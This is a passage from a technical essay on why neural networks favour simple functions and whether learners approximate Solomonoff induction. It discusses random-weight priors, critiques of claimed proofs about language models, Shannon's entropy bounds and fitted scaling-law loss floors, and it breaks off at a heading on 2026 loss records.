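Networks with random weights compute simple functions far more often than complex ones. In small networks, a function's probability falls roughly exponentially with its complexity, much as in Solomonoff's prior. When researchers weaken this bias, trained networks still fit their training data but predict new cases much worse. These measurements use compression and similar estimates in place of Kolmogorov complexity itself, and it is still a conjecture that a network's prior resembles a prior over programs.

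### Random weights as random programs

The universal prior comes from feeding coin flips to a reference machine. A neural network can replace the machine, with its weights as the program. The prior probability of a function f, written P(f), is then the share of random weight draws for which the network computes f. This prior depends on the network's design and on how the weights are drawn, not on any training data. It may therefore affect how the network treats data unlike its training data, a case the meta-training theorem doesn't cover.

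The smallest example is a single neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its weights, w₁ and w₂, are drawn from the same bell curve centred on zero, and it outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero.

| Outputs for inputs 00, 01, 10, 11 | Function | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | Always 0 | 1/4 |
| 0111 | 1 if either input is 1 | 1/4 |
| 0011 | Copies the first input | 1/8 |
| 0101 | Copies the second input | 1/8 |
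| 0010 | 1 only for the input 10 | 1/8 |
| 0100 | 1 only for the input 01 | 1/8 |
| The other ten | | 0 |

Each possible number of 1s among the outputs, from 0 to 3, has a probability of 1/4. The preprint *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2019 theorem that every possible number of 1s is equally likely for a neuron of this kind with any number of inputs. With seven inputs there are 128 possible numbers, from 0 to 127. The only function with no 1s is "always 0", so its probability is 1/128. If all 2¹²⁸ functions of seven inputs were equally likely, its probability would be about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

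### Measuring the prior

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured the prior of a network with seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 neurons, which can compute almost all of the 2¹²⁸ functions. They drew up to ten billion sets of weights and ranked the resulting functions by frequency. The frequencies followed a simple formula with nothing to adjust:

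P(function of rank r) = 1 / (r × ln 2¹²⁸), or about 1 / (89r).

The most common function then has a probability of about 1%. If the formula holds for all ranks, probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, but a sample of ten billion can cover only about the top ten of those orders.

To measure complexity, they wrote each function as the list of its 128 outputs and applied a version of the compression method LZ76. Every function that came up often had low complexity. The probabilities stayed below a limit of the form

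P(f) ≤ 2^(−aC(f) + b),

where C(f) is the estimated complexity, and a and b depend on the network and the complexity measure but not on f.

The limit comes from the same reasoning as Levin's coding theorem. The network's prior can serve as a code, so a very probable function has a short description, as long as the network's design is easy to describe. A prior that made all functions equally likely would also obey the limit, so this argument doesn't show that a bias exists. Valle Pérez and colleagues needed the experiment to show that some functions are far more probable than others.

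### Weakening the bias

A network might have a simple prior but generalize well for some other reason. To test this, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, changed the strength of the bias toward simple functions by varying σ, the spread of the random weights. They used ten-layer networks with an S-shaped activation function (tanh). When σ is large, these networks become chaotic, so small differences between two inputs grow from layer to layer. In the limit of infinite width, depth and σ, the outputs for different inputs are independent coin flips, so every function is equally likely.

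Mingard and colleagues estimated that even at σ = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so the prior has to fall just as fast to keep complex functions from dominating. If P(f) is proportional to 2^(−C), the functions at each level of complexity have the same total probability. If it is proportional to 2^(−0.9C), those of complexity 120 are together 256 times as probable as those of complexity 40. Mingard and colleagues found that at σ = 1 the total probability was nearly the same at every level, but at σ = 8 almost all of it lay with complex functions.

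They then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors and tested them on the other 64. There are 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. On simple targets, the σ = 1 network made far fewer errors than the σ = 8 network. On very complex targets, both did badly.

In another test, the networks trained on 100 inputs, and Mingard and colleagues discarded every solution above a complexity limit. The random learner's error grew steadily as they raised the limit beyond the target's complexity. The σ = 1 network's error hardly changed, because that network rarely found complex solutions. In 10,000 runs, it found no solutions with a complexity above about 70, while all the solutions the σ = 8 network found were above that level.

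Fully connected networks trained on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs also did worse as σ or the number of layers increased. This fits the same explanation, but larger weights and more layers may also affect training. The small experiment is better evidence because Mingard and colleagues could calculate what the prior alone predicted.

### Does gradient descent follow the prior?

If a learner drew random weights until the network fitted all m training examples, its chance of ending with any particular function that fits them would be proportional to P(f). This is exact Bayesian updating. A function that is wrong on a fraction e of all inputs fits m random examples with probability of about (1 − e)^m. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 random examples about once in 850 attempts. Mingard and colleagues used the prior and these probabilities to predict how complex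 the learned functions would be. Their predictions matched the main features of the trained networks' results for both values of σ and for several targets and training-set sizes.

Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the seven-input network on 118 inputs and counted how often it found each function that fitted them. The frequencies were close to the probabilities from an approximate Bayesian calculation for infinitely wide networks. However, ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) did not reach zero training error on this task, so they used two variants of it. The agreement also became much worse when they reduced the calculation's assumed spread of weights from 10 to 1. In other experiments, the weights of trained networks had about a tenth of the variance they had assumed, and using the measured value made their guarantees useless. They suggest that SGD may favour good solutions more strongly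 than random sampling does.

A 2021 study by several of the same researchers found a similar match for larger networks on images and film reviews. Most of these comparisons come from one group at Oxford, but Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues argued in 2023 that networks can generalize without any special bias from gradient descent. Infinitely wide networks provide some further support, because researchers can calculate their Bayesian predictions without running SGD, and these predictions generalize nearly as well as those of trained networks on standard image sets.

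So the prior may explain why networks generalize at all, while the training method accounts for some of the differences between them. Mingard and colleagues cite a finding that training with small batches instead of large ones improves accuracy by up to 5%. They also expect much of the success of models such as GPT-4 to come from biases that arise during training, including the way networks learn useful internal features, and sampling random weights can't measure those biases.

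### From Lempel–Ziv to Kolmogorov

Any prior favours simplicity in some code, so these results are interesting as evidence about Kolmogorov complexity only if researchers choose the complexity measure independently of the network. Valle Pérez and colleagues used several such measures: LZ76, the size of the smallest logical formula they could find for the function, and two measures of how often changing an input changes the output. All of them gave similar results. Among targets with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, the network still made more errors on those with higher LZ complexity, so the result isn't just a preference for functions whose outputs are mostly 0 or mostly 1.

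LZ76 misses some patterns that a short program can produce, such as the digits of π. In one test, some target functions generated by random networks had the highest LZ complexity, yet the trained network predicted them better than chance. It did not do so for truly random functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues conclude that the bias captures a stronger notion of simplicity than LZ76 does. That notion still cannot fully match Kolmogorov complexity on pseudorandom functions, which have short programs but look random to any fast learner.

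A more basic problem is that K depends on the choice of reference machine, so it gives no fixed ranking of functions as small as 128 bits. This dependence matters less for large sets of images, but for those, both Valle Pérez and colleagues and Mingard and colleagues used a much cruder measure, the share of inputs that have a differently labelled input nearby. So neither kind of experiment can distinguish a prior based on K from one based on another reasonable measure of simplicity.

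The universal prior gives every function with a short program a substantial probability, which is why its regret is bounded. These experiments do not show that neural networks do the same. The limit on P(f) is only an upper bound, so it allows simple functions to be rare, and some are. In tests with five inputs, Mingard and colleagues never saw the function with outputs 10011001… in 100 million draws, although it only checks whether the last two inputs are equal.

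Finally, a network's prior is computable, so it can't be the universal prior. Mingard and colleagues accept this and describe the similarity between the two priors as qualitative. Sterkenburg is sceptical of using Solomonoff induction to explain deep learning at all.

### Narrow networks inside wide ones

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo et al., 2024) gives the missing lower bound, at least for functions that a narrow network can compute. Suppose a network has 100 inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, or 101,000 weights in all, and each weight takes one of 16 values at random. Specifying every weight takes 404,000 bits. But if ten neurons are enough to compute a function, the network will compute it whenever ten of its neurons have the right 1,010 weights and the output weights of the other 990 are zero. This fixes 2,000 weights, or 8,000 bits, and leaves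 the rest free, so the function's probability is at least 2^(−8,000).

This matters for learning because of a bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues use. Let P(S) be the probability that random weights fit all m training examples. If the learner samples random weights that fit, then with probability at least 1 − δ its expected error on new examples satisfies

−ln(1 − error) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

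If the ten-neuron function produced the labels, P(S) is at least 2^(−8,000), and about 110,000 examples guarantee an error of at most 5%. If the lower limit were only 2^(−404,000), the same guarantee would require about 5.5 million examples. Buzaglo and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed depends mainly on the size of the narrow network rather than the wide one. The theorem covers random networks that fit the data, so it applies to trained networks only to the extent that gradient descent resembles random sampling.

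Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, instead considers ResNets with the smallest possible weights. Each layer of a ResNet adds a correction to its input. Jacot relates a weighted sum of the absolute values of the weights to the size of the smallest circuit that approximates the same function. Minimizing this sum finds a circuit whose number of nodes is "within a power of 2 of being optimal". The result covers functions whose circuits may grow faster than 1/ε² as the allowed error ε shrinks. In this range, the set of functions within a given size limit is convex, so it also contains the average of any two of its members.

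A circuit can be much larger than the shortest program for the same function because circuits have no loops. A 100-bit program that runs for a million steps may need a circuit with a million gates. Musat's theorem could link weights to K because its transformers run the same layer repeatedly. Networks that pass their input through a fixed number of different layers should probably be compared with a prior that penalizes running time.

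### Bayesian learning over weights

Bushnaq (2025) makes the comparison with Solomonoff induction more directly in *From SLT to AIT*. The argument starts with programs that are all N bits long and have equal prior weight. If C bits are enough to describe a predictor, the remaining N − C bits can be anything, so at least 2^(N−C) of the 2^N programs make the same predictions. Their combined weight is at least 2^(−C), as in Solomonoff's prior. The same reasoning works if every program's time and memory are limited, although the mixture of programs is then compared only with predictors that stay within these limits.

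In a network, the unused bits become directions in which the weights can change without much effect on the output. Suppose the weights are equally likely to lie anywhere in a region of volume V. Choose a good set of weights w*, and let V_ε be the volume of all the weights whose log-probabilities stay within ε bits of those of w* on every possible input. After n labels, a Bayesian average over the whole region satisfies

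total log loss ≤ loss of w* + nε + log₂(V/V_ε).

If V_ε is a fraction 2^(−1,000) of the region and ε is 0.001 bits, the regret relative to w* after 100,000 labels is at most 1,100 bits. Unlike ordinary generalization bounds, this one does not require the test data to resemble the training data. If a network learns to classify animals from outdoor photographs, the bound still holds when later photographs are taken indoors. But the bound is useful only if w* predicts well indoors too, and V_ε may be very small because the predictions have to match on every input.

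The bound holds for any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, so it doesn't show that networks resemble programs. To show that, Bushnaq would need to prove that each prior can imitate the other with a modest fixed overhead. Bushnaq thinks a computer with enough time and memory can probably imitate the network in this way. The converse is "likely false" for arbitrary architectures, because many of them can't run general programs.

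Transformers that write out intermediate steps can run general programs, but Bushnaq has not been able to prove the converse even for them. Unused weights tend to interfere with the computation, and preventing this multiplies the number of bits a program needs instead of adding a fixed amount. If the multiplier were 10, a 1,000-bit program would need 10,000 bits. In the earlier example, 990 of the 2,000 fixed weights likewise only switch off unused neurons. The claim that Bayesian learning over a network's weights amounts to induction over bounded programs is therefore still a conjecture. Even a proof would not cover gradient descent, which finds one set of weights instead of averaging over all of them.

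### Where the bias hurts

No learner does better than chance when its results are averaged over all possible functions, so a bias that helps on simple targets must hurt on others. One example is parity, which is 1 when the number of 1s in the input is odd. Mingard and colleagues found that networks sometimes did worse than chance on parity, even though a short program can compute it. A likely reason is that changing any one bit of the input reverses the answer, while random networks tend to give similar inputs the same output.

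The bias can also favour a rule that is too simple. If most photographs of cows in a training set show grass, a network may learn to detect grass and fail on a cow on a beach. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a problem engineers have failed to solve for decades probably relies on such a shortcut. It proposes training a small network first. If that network does well on a task thought to be hard, the dataset probably contains a shortcut, and developers can use the small network's results to reweight the examples when they train the full network. The method requires developers to know beforehand that the task is hard, because a simple solution to an easy task may be correct.

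## Does it mean anything to say that a learner approximates Solomonoff induction?

Saying that a learner approximates Solomonoff induction means very little on its own, because for any computable predictor we can find a reference machine and a cut-off that make it an approximation. The claim becomes informative if we fix both before measuring the learner's regret. A recent defence of Solomonoff induction makes the choice of machine less arbitrary by measuring program length relative to what a learner already knows, but it assumes unlimited computation. A published proof that language models approximate Solomonoff induction fails because it builds the trained model into the reference machine.

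### Any predictor can qualify

The usual way to approximate M is to limit the length and running time of programs and then raise the limits. Sterkenburg points out that any computable predictor can be a stage in this process. For example, a predictor might always give 1 a probability of 0.7, whatever it has seen. We can design a reference machine on which the one-bit program 0 runs this predictor and every other program starts with a hundred 1s. The machine is still universal because it can run any program after the hundred 1s. But if we allow only programs of fewer than 100 bits, the mixture contains only this predictor, so it also always gives 1 a probability of 0.7. As the limits rise, the mixture approaches M for that machine.

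Sterkenburg concludes that "approximating Solomonoff induction" would describe machine learning equally well whatever methods the field had adopted. As advice, approximating Solomonoff induction is also weak. Researchers can't use it to decide which machine to prefer or which approximations work better in the short term, and every approximation loses the ability to learn all computable sources, which was the point of the ideal. The remaining advice is roughly to consider as many hypotheses as possible, and Sterkenburg asks whether all the math was needed for that.

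M's preference for short programs doesn't help its predictions much. They converge because M gives every computable source some weight, and the proof works however the weights are spread. The weights matter when data are limited, because the mixture's total log loss can exceed that of a source with weight w by up to log₂(1/w) bits. Even then, preferring short programs helps only if the reference machine gives short programs to the sources that actually occur.

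### How bad can a machine be?

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct bad priors by mixing other predictors with M. For any computable predictor ρ, 0.999ρ + 0.001M is also a universal prior. Suppose ρ predicts a million 0s followed by endless 1s. After a million 0s, the new prior assigns probability close to 1 to the next symbol being a 1, while M on an ordinary machine predicts another 0. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* calls machines whose priors favor such sequences "gruesome", after Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue" emeralds, which are green if already observed and blue otherwise.

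If the next symbol is another 0, ρ is ruled out and the new prior predicts as M does from then on. The new prior's total loss exceeds M's by at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. A bad machine therefore adds only a limited loss, although that loss can come when it matters most. A worse machine can cause errors throughout a short sequence. Leike and Hutter note that if the shortest program for a sequence has more than m bits, nothing guarantees fewer than m errors in the first m symbols.

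For AIXI the damage can be permanent, as with the prior described earlier that treats any change of behaviour as catastrophic. Leike and Hutter show how to build such a prior around any computable policy. They give weight 1/2 to an environment that gives no reward after the first departure from the policy, and weight ε/2 to the ordinary universal mixture. While the agent follows the policy, both predict the same observations, so no evidence can change their relative weights. With rewards between 0 and 1, departing is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is 0.0099 if ε is 0.01. AIXI then keeps to the policy whenever it expects an average reward above 0.01 from doing so. Extra exploration can reduce the problem, but then the agent no longer simply follows its universal prior.

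### Approximations that never agree

Neth argues that defenders of Solomonoff induction can't rely on both of their usual replies to objections. One is that the choice of machine stops mattering with enough data, because all versions of M converge almost surely. The other is that M is uncomputable but has computable approximations. Convergence requires the priors to agree about which events have probability zero. All versions of M agree in the relevant sense, but every computable predictor gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Different approximations can exclude different sequences, so they may not converge.

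Suppose that approximation A includes a program for the binary digits of π and approximation B excludes it. When the data are those digits, A soon predicts each one with near certainty, while B may keep giving each a probability of one half. More data increases the disagreement, because A's probability that the digits of π will continue forever approaches one, while B's stays at zero. Neth cites a general theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, the first must also give positive probability to the same evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement.

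Two approximations won't diverge like this if they average over the same finite set of predictors, even with different positive weights, because neither can fall far behind the other on any sequence. But requiring this of all approximations would rule out some computable sequences in advance, which Solomonoff's theory was designed to avoid.

Someone might instead adopt M itself as a prior and use the approximations only to calculate it, but Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior. The dilemma isn't a problem for Bayesians who regard priors as personal assumptions, because they never expected a universal prior.

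### Counting only what a learner doesn't already have

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity depends on the language and that any prior favours short descriptions in some code. They illustrate the problem with functions that take and return whole numbers from 0 to 18. Suppose f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit, split equally among the 19 possible values of f(0). One is f(x) = x, which most people would guess and which gives f(0) = 0. Another is f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with remainders taken after division by 19, which gives f(0) = 9.

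Experience with earlier functions can't settle the matter by itself, because predicting which kind of function comes next is another problem of the same form. Ebtekar and colleagues make this objection to a 2024 paper by Micah Goldblum and colleagues, which explains the success of neural networks by their bias toward low complexity, which real data also tends to have. Ebtekar and colleagues don't dispute the bias, but they ask what the complexity is relative to and why past success should justify relying on that bias.

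They answer by favouring what is accessible to the learner over what is simple in some absolute sense. The text of *Hamlet* takes more than a million bits to write out, fewer as a compressed file, and only one short command on a computer with internet access. They therefore let the reference machine read a store q that contains everything the learner already has. Only information missing from q makes a program long. If the learner has a more suitable programming language, q also contains an interpreter for it, so the choice of the underlying machine matters less.

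Let M^q be the universal prior on this machine, and let p be the code of a rival predictor. The information that p contains about the data x, beyond what is in q, is

I(p : x) = (loss of M^q on x) − (loss of M^(q,p) on x),

where M^(q,p) can read both q and p. This is the number of bits that reading p would save. The theorem states that

(loss of M^q on x) − (loss of the rival on x) ≤ I(p : x) + c,

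where c depends only on the underlying machine. The proof is short. A universal predictor that can read p can also run it, so it loses at most c bits more than the rival does. M^q can therefore fall behind the rival only by what reading p would have saved, plus c.

Taken alone, this is close to a restatement of the definition, but a second theorem makes it a substantive claim. If a program of ℓ bits generates p using only q and random numbers, then p contains on average at most about ℓ bits of further information about x, so no short program can reliably produce a much better predictor than q.

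Suppose x is a billion characters of text from next year, or 8 billion bits uncompressed. A rival with the text built in would predict it with zero loss, but its code would contain all the missing information. A language model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 112 billion bits. The older regret bound counts the weights as part of the program, so it allows the model to beat M by more bits than the text contains and therefore guarantees nothing. But if q contains the training data and the training program adds 100,000 bits, the weights contain on average at most about 100,000 bits of further information. The random starting weights make the code longer without adding information about next year's text. M^q's regret is then at most about 0.0001 bits per character, apart from c.

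The guarantee holds because M^q has unlimited computation and can, in effect, train the network itself. It can fail badly for a learner with limited time. In the earlier example of a pseudorandom generator, if q contains the generator's program, a rival with the 128-bit seed built in has at most about 128 bits of further information. This limits M^q's regret accordingly, but a fast learner without the seed would lose about a million bits.

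No computable predictor can replace M^q in the theorem either, because the opponent described earlier, which runs the predictor and bets against it, can win by an unlimited amount with only limited information about the data. The theorem therefore justifies M^q as a standard of comparison for a given stock of knowledge, but it doesn't show that any real network comes close to M^q. Ebtekar and colleagues cite suggestive evidence that real networks do, including the simplicity bias of random networks and a claimed proof about language models.

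### The claimed proof for language models

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, claim to prove that training approximates the universal prior and that next-token prediction approximates Solomonoff induction. The argument has five steps:

1. Compress a text x with a language model and arithmetic coding. The model's weights, the compressed text, its number of symbols and a random seed make up a program that prints x and then continues it.
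2. The weights stay fixed after training, so build them into the reference machine. The program now needs only the other three parts.
3. Add up 2^(−length) for these programs over all seeds, and call the total M̄(x). The sum M(x) includes the same programs, so M̄(x) ≤ M(x).
4. Training makes the compressed text shorter, so M̄(x) rises towards M(x).
5. Divide M̄ for x plus one more symbol by M̄(x). Apart from a factor that is the same for every symbol, the answer is the language model's own prediction, so that prediction approximates M's.

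Step 2 makes the reference machine depend on the model. Each new set of weights defines a new machine and therefore a new M, so training is not approaching a fixed target. If the machine were chosen beforehand, a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights would add as many as 112 billion bits to every program. The construction would also work equally well with a poor model, such as the rule that always gives 1 a probability of 0.7.

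Step 4 shows at most that the lower bound M̄(x) rises, not that it gets close to M(x). If M(x) is 2^(−100) and training raises M̄(x) from 2^(−1,000) to 2^(−900), M̄(x) is still too small by a factor of 2^800. Training also can't raise M̄ for every text, because the model's probabilities for all texts of a given length add up to 1. Wan and Mei use a code that takes about 2 extra bits per symbol, so M̄ shrinks relative to M by at least a factor of about four with every symbol. Ordinary arithmetic coding adds only about 2 bits per sequence, so using it would remove most of the gap caused by the code.

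Step 5 is circular. M̄ comes from the model's probabilities, so the division just recovers them. They resemble M's predictions only if M̄ is already close enough to M, which the proof was supposed to establish. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) reports that a later version of Wan and Mei's paper explicitly assumes this closeness.

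The construction shows that a language model is one member of Solomonoff's mixture, but every other computable predictor is also a member. A member can predict very differently from the mixture as a whole.

Wan and Mei also tested an idea suggested by their theory, that the most useful examples to put in a prompt are those to whose correct labels the model assigns low probability. They tested four models on spam detection, emotion recognition and news classification, with ten examples in each prompt. Examples with improbable labels gave higher accuracy than examples with probable ones in all 12 comparisons, by 0.1 to 13.5 percentage points. This may be useful in practice, but it is weak evidence for the theory, since many kinds of learner gain more from examples they would get wrong. Wan and Mei also did not test randomly chosen examples for comparison.

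### A claim that could fail

Sterkenburg's construction works because the machine is chosen to suit the predictor. A tester can prevent this by fixing the machine and the limits on program length and running time before anyone looks at the learner. The claim to test is then that the learner's total loss never exceeds the resulting mixture's by more than a stated number of bits.

If the limits are 20 bits and 1,000 steps, for example, there are about two million such programs, and running them all takes only about two billion steps. If one of them keeps printing zeros, the mixture loses at most 20 bits on a run of 1,000 zeros, while the 0.7 rule loses 1,737 bits. The test should report the worst results as well as the average, because a learner can have a nearly perfect average and still fail completely on a rare source.

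Zenil and colleagues ran such a test on 26 language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, using streams of digits from a declared class of 177,591 programs. They compared the models with a Krichevsky–Trofimov code, which predicts from symbol counts. A mixture that gives this code a weight of 0.10 can never do worse than the code by more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. After 24 symbols, every model exceeded that limit, with a gap of 4.5 bits for the best model, 36.5 for the median and 128 for the worst. On streams of 256 symbols, the gap levelled off at 7 to 13 bits for the three models closest to the limit but kept growing for others.

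The limit of 3.32 bits depends on the chosen weight. A mixture that gave the code a weight between 1/128 and about 1/8,000 could level off at an extra loss of 7 to 13 bits, so those three results are compatible with Bayesian averaging. The models whose extra loss kept growing are better evidence against it. But the models also gave some probability to symbols that the programs never print. A model that always reserved 10% for such symbols would lose about 39 bits over 256 digits for that reason alone. A good Bayesian mixture would learn to stop doing this, so it is a failure of prediction, though perhaps not a failure to find the pattern in the digits.

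Zenil and colleagues also argue that minimizing log loss can't by itself produce Solomonoff induction. This is true when the training data is ordinary text, but the limitation comes from the data as much as from the objective. The meta-training theorem implies that the same objective would produce a program-weighted mixture if the training data came from one and training were perfect.

Low regret on one set of data may still have more than one explanation. The informal GPT-2 project described earlier, *LLM in-context learning as approximating Solomonoff*, was an attempt to disprove the claim in its title. GPT-2 did reasonably well on the output of random programs, but the project's author was still unsure whether the model was approximating Solomonoff induction or doing "something else". A test that separates the two needs sequences on which the program mixture and simpler methods, such as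 context tree weighting, make clearly different predictions.

Exact tests can cover only short programs, because each extra bit of length doubles the number of possible programs. A learner that matched the mixture over programs of up to 20 bits could still miss every pattern that needs a 60-bit program.

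## How much better could prediction of the real world become?

Even if a language model's loss on ordinary text is far above M's, it may be impossible to build a much better predictor. Part of the difference could come from structure that only an infeasibly long computation would find, and even M can't predict coin flips or facts that its data don't contain. The room for improvement is the loss that a better but still practical learner would avoid, and no theorem gives its size. Records that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 show that their 2023 models had plenty of room for improvement, but not how much is left.

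### Four parts of the loss

Suppose a predictor loses 0.80 bits per character on new text. The table splits this loss in two imaginary ways.

| Part of the loss | Example | Split A | Split B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | The result of a dice roll | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Facts missing from the predictor's data | The name of the writer's dentist | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Structure that takes too much computation to find | The rest of an encrypted file | 0.05 | 0.20 |
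| Structure that a better affordable learner would find | A clue in a detective story | 0.20 | 0.05 |

If M had the same data and had already learned what it could from them, it would lose 0.55 bits per character in both splits, so the predictor is equally far from the ideal in each. But a better learner could reduce the predictor's loss by 0.20 bits in split A and only 0.05 in split B. A test on new text measures only the total loss of 0.80 bits, which is the same in both splits, so we can't use it to tell them apart.

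Whether a forecasting error counts as noise or missing information depends on what the predictor could have observed. If small errors in measuring the atmosphere double every two days, instruments a thousand times as precise would extend a weather forecast by about 20 days. No better analysis of the old measurements could do the same. Much of what looks like noise in a forecast is missing data that more weather stations could provide.

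The border between feasible and infeasible computation also moves as hardware and algorithms improve. Finzi and colleagues avoid setting a permanent border by defining time-bounded entropy relative to a chosen time limit. Nearly all the loss in predicting a secure cipher's output could be removed only by computing for longer than the limit allows, but nobody knows the corresponding share for novels or rainfall.

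### Physics from a falling apple

The best-known argument that prediction could become much better is Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, a civilization of very intelligent people receives short messages from outside its universe, years apart, and works out the physics of the world they came from. Yudkowsky also claims that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

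Solomonoff's convergence theorem seems to support this. If a 10,000-bit program generates the data, M's expected total squared error is at most about 6,900, however long the data are. A single million-pixel webcam frame, at 8 bits per pixel, holds 8 million bits. On this view, finding the laws of physics takes very little data, and people are slow to find them because they waste most of what they see.

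But the program in the theorem has to produce the frames, not just encode the laws, so it must also describe the apple, the light, the grass and the camera. That description could take millions of bits. Alternatively, a short program might simulate the whole universe from its beginning and then locate the webcam. M includes that program, but no computer inside the universe could run it.

The frames also contain almost no evidence for general relativity over Newton's theory. Near the Earth's surface the two differ by about one part in a billion, or about a nanometre over a fall of one metre. If a pixel covers a millimetre, the difference is about a million times too small to see. M gives every computable theory, including general relativity, some weight before the first frame, so Yudkowsky's claim is almost trivially true of M. Three frames would hardly change the odds between the two theories,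 and the longer one would remain less probable by about a factor of two for each extra bit in its description.

A real machine has to find a hypothesis before it can consider it. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, made this kind of objection to Yudkowsky's essay. It argued that limited data leave too many explanations open, and that even a higher intelligence can't simply skip the computation needed to search through them. Trying every program in turn would take far too long, as it would for AIXItl.

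Physicists found general relativity without blind search, so we can't infer what a good learner needs from the computation blind search takes. Albert Einstein started from existing mathematics and physics, and some of the relevant data had been available for decades. Urbain Le Verrier reported in 1859 that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed, and general relativity explained the discrepancy in 1915. A better reasoner might have found the explanation earlier from the same observations, in which case part of the loss in those years belongs in the fourth row of the table.

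As Ebtekar and colleagues note, the additive constants in M's guarantee become large when M is compared with specialized methods, so a physicist who already knows calculus may predict better than M for a long time if M is defined with an ordinary reference machine. If M's input includes everything the physicist knows, the physicist's advantage shrinks, but so does the number of bits M could save compared with other predictors.

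Years of research on alternative optimizers have produced few that train neural networks faster in practice, which is evidence that the known alternatives to gradient descent are not much better. Some people go further and argue that gradient descent on large networks is already close to the best possible inference. The research doesn't show this, because undiscovered methods could still be much better, and most of the research compared optimizers for the same kinds of network on the same kinds of data.

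### People, machines and English

Could we find the floor by measuring it? Claude Shannon tried in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). A person read a passage, guessed the next letter, and kept guessing until correct. Let qᵢ be the share of letters that took i guesses. Shannon showed that the entropy H, the average loss of a perfect predictor with the same context, satisfies

Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ H ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ,

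provided that the person always guesses letters in their true order of probability.

Suppose someone guessing the next letter of a text needs one guess for 80% of letters, two for 10%, three for 5% and four for 5%. The upper limit on the entropy is 1.02 bits per letter, which would be correct if the four likeliest letters always had probabilities of 80%, 10%, 5% and 5%. The lower limit is 0.5 bits, which would be correct if the next letter were certain 70% of the time, one of two equally likely letters 10% of the time, and one of four equally likely letters 20% of the time. Both cases produce the same distribution of guess counts. With 100 letters of context, Shannon's limits were about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

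In a 1978 experiment, Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on the next letter instead. With 27 symbols (the alphabet and the space) and odds of 27 to 1, a bettor's loss per letter is log₂ 27, or 4.75 bits, minus the average number of times the bettor's money doubles per letter. The loss was about 1.3 bits per letter. This is an ordinary log loss, so it is only an upper limit on the entropy.

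Current compressors are already inside Shannon's range. The Hutter Prize record is 0.89 bits per character, and Nacrith compressed a new document to 0.72 bits per byte, not counting the model's weights. The comparison is rough, because Shannon's text had no capitals or punctuation and Wikipedia is full of markup. A loss below 0.6 bits would not contradict Shannon, because his lower limit assumes that people guess in the right order, which they don't.

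People are poor at predicting the next token. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues compared them with language models in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022), on how often their first guess was right and on perplexity, a standard measure based on log loss. People did worse on both than even one of the smallest versions of GPT-3. Outperforming people therefore doesn't show that a model is close to the lowest possible loss. That small version was also much worse than people at writing, coding and answering questions, so a lower loss on text doesn't by itself mean a better understanding of the world.

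Every predictor's loss on fresh text is an upper bound on the entropy of that kind of text, apart from sampling error. No experiment has produced a comparable lower bound without an assumption such as Shannon's.

### Fitted floors

Researchers who train language models often estimate a floor by extrapolation. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the losses of more than 400 models with

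L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. They estimated E at 1.69 nats per token. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues tried to reconstruct the data from a chart in the paper, fitted the same formula again and got 1.82.

The difference matters because the models were already close to both floors. Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, is about 0.25 nats above the floor in the first fit and about 0.16 nats above it in the second. Correcting the fit therefore removes more than a third of the apparent room for improvement.

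A longer series of measurements might not help much. Compare these two curves, where C is the amount of computation:

| Computation C | 2.0 + 0.5 × C^(−0.1) | 1.8 + 0.7 × C^(−0.064) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.500 | 2.500 |
| 10 | 2.397 | 2.404 |
| 100 | 2.315 | 2.321 |
| 1,000 | 2.251 | 2.250 |
| Infinite | 2.000 | 1.800 |

The two curves never differ by more than 0.01 over a thousandfold range, a difference that variation between training runs could easily hide. At the top of the range, one curve still has 0.25 left to fall and the other has 0.45.

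A deeper problem with reading E as the noise in the text is that the formula describes one kind of network trained in one way on one mix of data, so E is at best the floor for that method. It includes everything the method would never learn, such as missing facts, structure that takes too much compute to find, and structure that a different architecture would have found. For example, the fitted floor of self-play learners on English text includes the vocabulary they never had a chance to learn.

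### The 2026 loss records

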